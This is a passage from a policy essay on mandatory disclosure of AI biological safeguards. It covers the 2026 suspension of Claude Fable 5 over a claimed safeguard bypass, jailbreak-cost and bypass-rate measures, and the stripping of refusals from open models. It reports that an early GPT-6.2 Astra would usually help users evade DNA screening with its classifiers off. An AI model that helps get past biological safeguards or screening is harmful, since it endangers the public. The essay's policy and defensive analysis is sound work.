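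Common reporting would also make mistakes easier to find. Reed and colleagues showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten human experts on several biology tests, but they could do so only because other papers had published the experts' scores. When a company leaves out its classifier's detection rate, outsiders have no other source for it.

Voluntary reports have improved a great deal, as OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows. But the companies that publish most tend to be those with results they can defend, and a mandate would matter most for companies that publish less.

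### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government forced a leading model offline without any agreed standard of evidence. The case mainly concerned hacking, but a dispute over biology could end the same way. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Officials reportedly gave it 90 minutes, according to SecureBio. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5 suspendus* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

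Officials believed that someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. CNN identified Amazon as the source of the claim, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details. The company said it had seen a demonstration that exposed a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It said the government had helped test the safeguards before launch, in an effort totaling thousands of hours, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It also argued that if every narrow flaw justified withdrawing a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. This account comes from a company whose newest products were offline, and outsiders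 can't check it against the government's evidence.

The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider. Neither side explained what Anthropic had changed technically. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners that the administration approved.

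A longer public report would probably not have prevented this, because the government had taken part in the testing and already knew more than a report would contain. But the two sides had no agreed definition of a serious bypass and no procedure for handling claims of one. The next month, FAR.AI estimated the cost of a universal jailbreak for each model, which is close to a common measure. If the law had required such an estimate before launch, officials and the company could at least have used the same figure in their dispute.

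SecureBio fears that officials will improvise again when a model develops dangerous biological capabilities. They would have less evidence to work from this time, because a dispute over biology might take months of laboratory work to settle.

### Objections to a mandate

Publication could help attackers even if companies withhold working bypasses and the names of weakly protected subjects, because a comparison of companies would show which model to use. Suppose 100 malicious people split evenly among four models, which stop 99%, 95%, 90% and 50% of the malicious people who use them. On average, 16 or 17 people get through. If all 100 read a published ranking and choose the weakest model, 50 get through. If the company behind that model then improves its safeguards to match the next weakest, at most about ten get through.

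A public ranking would show attackers which company's safeguards are weakest, so it is dangerous until that company improves. Attackers can already learn some of this by trying several chatbots, but a law shouldn't make it easier. A regulator could see the results first and give a company a fixed time to repair a serious weakness before publication. The regulator would also need the power to order the repair. Otherwise it would have to either withhold a bad result or publish a weakness that attackers could still exploit.

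Mandatory disclosure might also lead companies to produce paperwork without making anything safer. Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she warns that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) proposed tamper-evident records for design tools in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*. They similarly found that the technology was mature but institutions had little capacity to review the records and act on them. Requiring a few figures that a named official must read would be better than requiring a long report that nobody reads.

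The main concern for smaller companies is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs up to $600,000, which is 0.12% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 12% for one that earns $5 million. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act address this by giving larger developers more duties. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, argues in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that not every developer needs the same regulation.

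However, a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. A law could still require every developer to report but reduce the cost for small ones, for example by paying an independent evaluator to run their tests. This would also make it harder for large companies to use regulation against new competitors, a danger that Bogen and co-authors call "regulatory moats".

A mandate could also penalise companies that test their safeguards thoroughly. They will find more flaws than companies that barely try, and having to publish those flaws may make them look worse and invite lawsuits. The Fable 5 order gave companies another reason to keep quiet, since a reported bypass had led to the loss of a product. SecureBio proposes liability protection for developers that submit to independent tests and address the risks they identify. The protection would have to depend on addressing those risks,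 or a company could gain immunity by taking an easy test. Reports should also state how hard the testers tried, because two bypasses in 2,000 hours of attacks are better evidence of a strong safeguard than none in 20 hours.

The hardest objection to answer concerns open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says her team found in tests that several open models had capabilities comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. A company's report on its own classifiers doesn't show what people can do with those models. Foreign developers raise a similar problem, because a country can regulate a company that sells a service there but can't retrieve a file that people have already downloaded.

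A disclosure law can't close this gap, but open models are the easiest for outsiders to examine because anyone can download them. A government could pay evaluators to remove the safeguards from each major open model, wherever it comes from, and measure how much the model could then help with biological misuse. The government would write the report itself, without needing the developer's cooperation.

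### Dean Ball's case against regulating the model

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, went further in early 2024 and argued that governments should not try to prevent biological attacks by regulating AI models at all. His Hyperdimensional essay *AI Biorisk* begins by questioning the danger. He argued that language models were unlikely to add much to what was already on the internet, since they learn from it, and RAND had just found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without them.

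On enforcement, Ball argued that software spreads like other knowledge, and that what only a few companies could build then would soon be common. The French company Mistral had already released an open model that matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at a quarter of its size. He expected legitimate businesses to obey safety rules, but not people planning an attack. To keep dangerous tools from them, a government would have to remove models, data and software from the internet, which he thought impossible without something like China's Great Firewall.

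Physical equipment is easier to control because it comes from specialised suppliers. Ball would regulate exports of machines that make DNA, require companies to screen DNA orders, and make data centres and cloud laboratories (automated laboratories that scientists control remotely) check who their customers are.

Zhang and colleagues later found large gains for novices on computer-based tasks, which makes the first step of the argument much weaker. But Active Site's laboratory trial supports Ball's emphasis on physical work, since models did not clearly help novices finish that work.

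Ball's argument about enforcement is strongest against rules about which models may exist. A duty to disclose is much less demanding, and it applies to the company that provides the model, so it doesn't depend on attackers obeying the law. Ball himself complained that Anthropic would not publish the research behind its warnings, and wrote that "the public deserves to know more".

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that neither model safeguards nor screening is enough alone. People can run open models without company oversight, and AI-designed sequences can escape traditional screening. The effects of protections at different stages of an attack can also multiply. If better model safeguards halved the chance of success at one stage and better screening independently halved it at another, successful attacks would fall by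 three-quarters. But if a government could fund only one, screening, which Ball favors, would be the better choice because it also works against people who use open models.

### DNA screening and RAND's wider defences

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order. Some screen each order by comparing it with known hazards and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. According to the Belfer Center, current American rules improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private supplier, so a malicious customer can look for a careless supplier. The center recommends screening all orders longer than 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Suppliers would also have to verify customers and report those who fail the check, and a central system would look for suspicious patterns across orders.

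In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons. According to Semafor, they warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions. Mandatory screening of DNA orders would serve that aim without regulating the three companies' own products, and DNA suppliers and their customers would bear most of the cost. That is a reason not to accept screening from AI companies as a substitute for rules on their models, though it is not a reason to oppose screening itself.

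Screening and disclosure can also support each other. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would usually help people evade DNA screening if its classifiers were off, and told OpenAI. The companies that do the screening had at least as much reason to know what the model could do. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense similarly argues that AI developers need information about biological threats from government officials to build good safeguards, and that officials need access to advanced models to understand them.

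RAND (2026) sets out a broader plan in its August report, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. It recommends nine measures:

- Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems.
- One expands the screening of products and customers for materials that could go into a weapon.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.
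- Three deter attacks through early warning, rapid response to outbreaks, and better ways to work out who was responsible.

The mixture reflects differences between attackers. Someone working alone may give up without the right materials or information. A state programme can probably get both, but might hold back if it thought the attack would fail or investigators would trace it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that RAND also wants companies to pool their warnings because a person might try several AI models and buy from several suppliers, and each company would see only ambiguous signs.

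A launch report cannot provide the disclosure this requires, because the warnings concern individual people and appear while a model is in use. Companies would have to share them continuously and in confidence. RAND cautions that some of its measures would take years to build, and that several would lose their effect if the United States acted alone. The measures could also slow research. Owens (2026) points out in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that RAND wants to protect some of the same data and tools that are producing medical advances. Guerra's answer is to produce more biological data but give only legitimate scientists access to the most dangerous sets.

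### Regulators, auditors, licences and lawsuits

Confidential reporting lets a company describe its weaknesses in full, as the European code already requires. But the public then has to trust officials to understand the report and act on it. The agreement that brought Fable 5 back shows the drawback of relying on private reporting alone, since users still don't know what made the model acceptable.

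Compulsory audits would let someone outside the company check its claims. The Belfer Center wants the government to set the safety outcomes and license private auditors to enforce them. That would partly answer Bogen, because an auditor with enforcement powers can do more than write a critical report. It would still matter who paid the auditors and whether they could afford to lose a client.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to examine powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their models and training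 and safety-test information. The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. A company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

Requiring approval could stop a dangerous release, which disclosure alone can't do. But officials would have to decide on limited evidence. Participants in Active Site's trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory, so running a similar trial within even a 60-day review would leave almost no time to recruit people or analyse the results. The NSA, whose main expertise is in intelligence and cybersecurity, would have to rely on benchmarks and red-teaming for biology, much as developers do. Approval is easiest to justify for open weights, because a company can't recall them after a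 mistake.

In the formula at the start of this section, liability raises the share of the harm that a company expects to pay for. Insurers can add to the pressure by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* explains why this would be difficult in biology. One company may supply the model, another the genetic material and a third the laboratory, and none of them sees the whole project. An outbreak can also cross borders, so it may be unclear which country's courts should decide the case.

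Liability would be weakest for the worst attacks, because the damage could exceed what any company could pay. If an epidemic caused $10 trillion of damage, Anthropic's entire value at its latest funding round, $965 billion, would cover less than a tenth of it. Liability also depends on disclosure. An insurer can't set a sensible price without knowing how often a safeguard fails, and a court would need test records to decide whether a developer had been careless.

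### Who supports what, and what they could gain

OpenAI backs part of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that on 15 September the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported the requirement for independent assessments, the first time OpenAI had backed such a federal mandate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats* specifies that OpenAI endorsed the provision for evaluators to work inside leading companies. OpenAI also endorsed three bills on biological data and says the bills would help prevent AI from increasing biological threats.

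The company could benefit from all of this. A federal mandate would impose the same costs on its rivals, and the original bill would have protected it from new state requirements. Better biological data could improve the biology models it sells. OpenAI was much less keen on the government deciding who could use GPT-5.6 Sol. It complied, but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

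Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The company already pays for unusually strict safeguards, so it would lose less than most competitors from a rule requiring all developers to publish refusal rates. It could lose more from a requirement to publish false alarms. Independent evaluators such as SecureBio would gain work from mandatory testing, so their advice deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

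President Trump rejected the industry's calls for regulation in September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump had long argued that the industry must grow freely for the United States to compete with China, though his administration then shut down Fable 5. His executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government early access to their models, but it explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

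Many legislators have an electoral reason to do more. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would set a national minimum that states could exceed. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Trump is in the White House.

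### A short model requirement

A law on biological safeguards could be brief. The following version would supplement existing duties to publish safety frameworks, and its time limits are starting points for debate.

1. A developer must file a safeguards report before releasing a model if it can't rule out that the model, without safeguards, would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This applies whatever the developer's revenue.
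2. The developer must report separately on each version or access programme that has different safeguards.
3. Each report must contain the public, confidential and attested items in the table below. The regulator may delay publication of a dangerous weakness for up to 60 days and order the developer to repair it.
4. The developer must repeat the main measurements every three months, and tell the regulator within 72 hours if it confirms a reusable bypass.
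5. The regulator may not penalise a developer for a flaw that it reports on time and repairs by the agreed date. It may penalise false statements, unexplained omissions and failure to make repairs.
6. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer must also report what the model can do after testers have removed its refusals.

| Subject | Public | Confidential, for the regulator | Attested by an independent body |
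|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model's classification, and the results that would have changed it | Full threat models and elicitation methods | The testers had a version that did not refuse, and suitable tools |
| Everyday errors | Rates of dangerous requests allowed and harmless requests blocked | The subjects with the weakest protection | The rates come from private prompts and the released version |
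| Resistance to attack | Testers' hours and skill, the number of distinct methods, and the overall result | Any bypass that still works | Repairs stop the bypasses that testers found |
| Coverage | The general safeguards for each type of user | Every product or customer with weaker protection | The settings match the company's account |
| Monitoring | The number of accounts closed for suspected biological misuse, and typical response times | Case records | The share of test accounts that the company detected |

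Most of the public column would fit on one page. The everyday error rates would be fairly cheap to update with an automatically graded benchmark such as BioTIER. Attestation would cost far more, but the regulator could pay for it when a developer is small.

If a company refused every question about biology to improve its figures, its false-alarm rate would approach 100%. It would also have to report on both its public version and the version it offers business customers, so weaker protections in the business version would appear in its report. The independent body would check the settings, so the company would have to lie to an inspector to hide that version.

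Suppose a developer's business partner tells officials it has got past a model's biological safeguards, as reportedly happened with Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Officials could test the method on private prompts and apply FAR.AI's cut-off for a reusable bypass, which is success on more than three-quarters of harmful requests. A success rate of 80% would give them clear grounds for an emergency restriction under whatever powers they had, while at 10% the developer would normally get a deadline for repairs. Officials would still need some discretion, because a bypass that works on only a few questions could be serious if those questions are the most dangerous ones.

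Suppose a start-up with $5 million in revenue wants to publish the weights of a capable model. A publicly funded evaluator removes the refusals, runs the standard tests and finds that the model performs as well as the leading closed ones. The start-up has complied at little cost, and the regulator knows about the danger before anyone can download the model. But the six rules would not let the regulator stop the release. Legislators who want the regulator to have that power could add a review like Gottheimer's for open weights alone. A month's delay would be a small burden, given that nobody could reverse the release.
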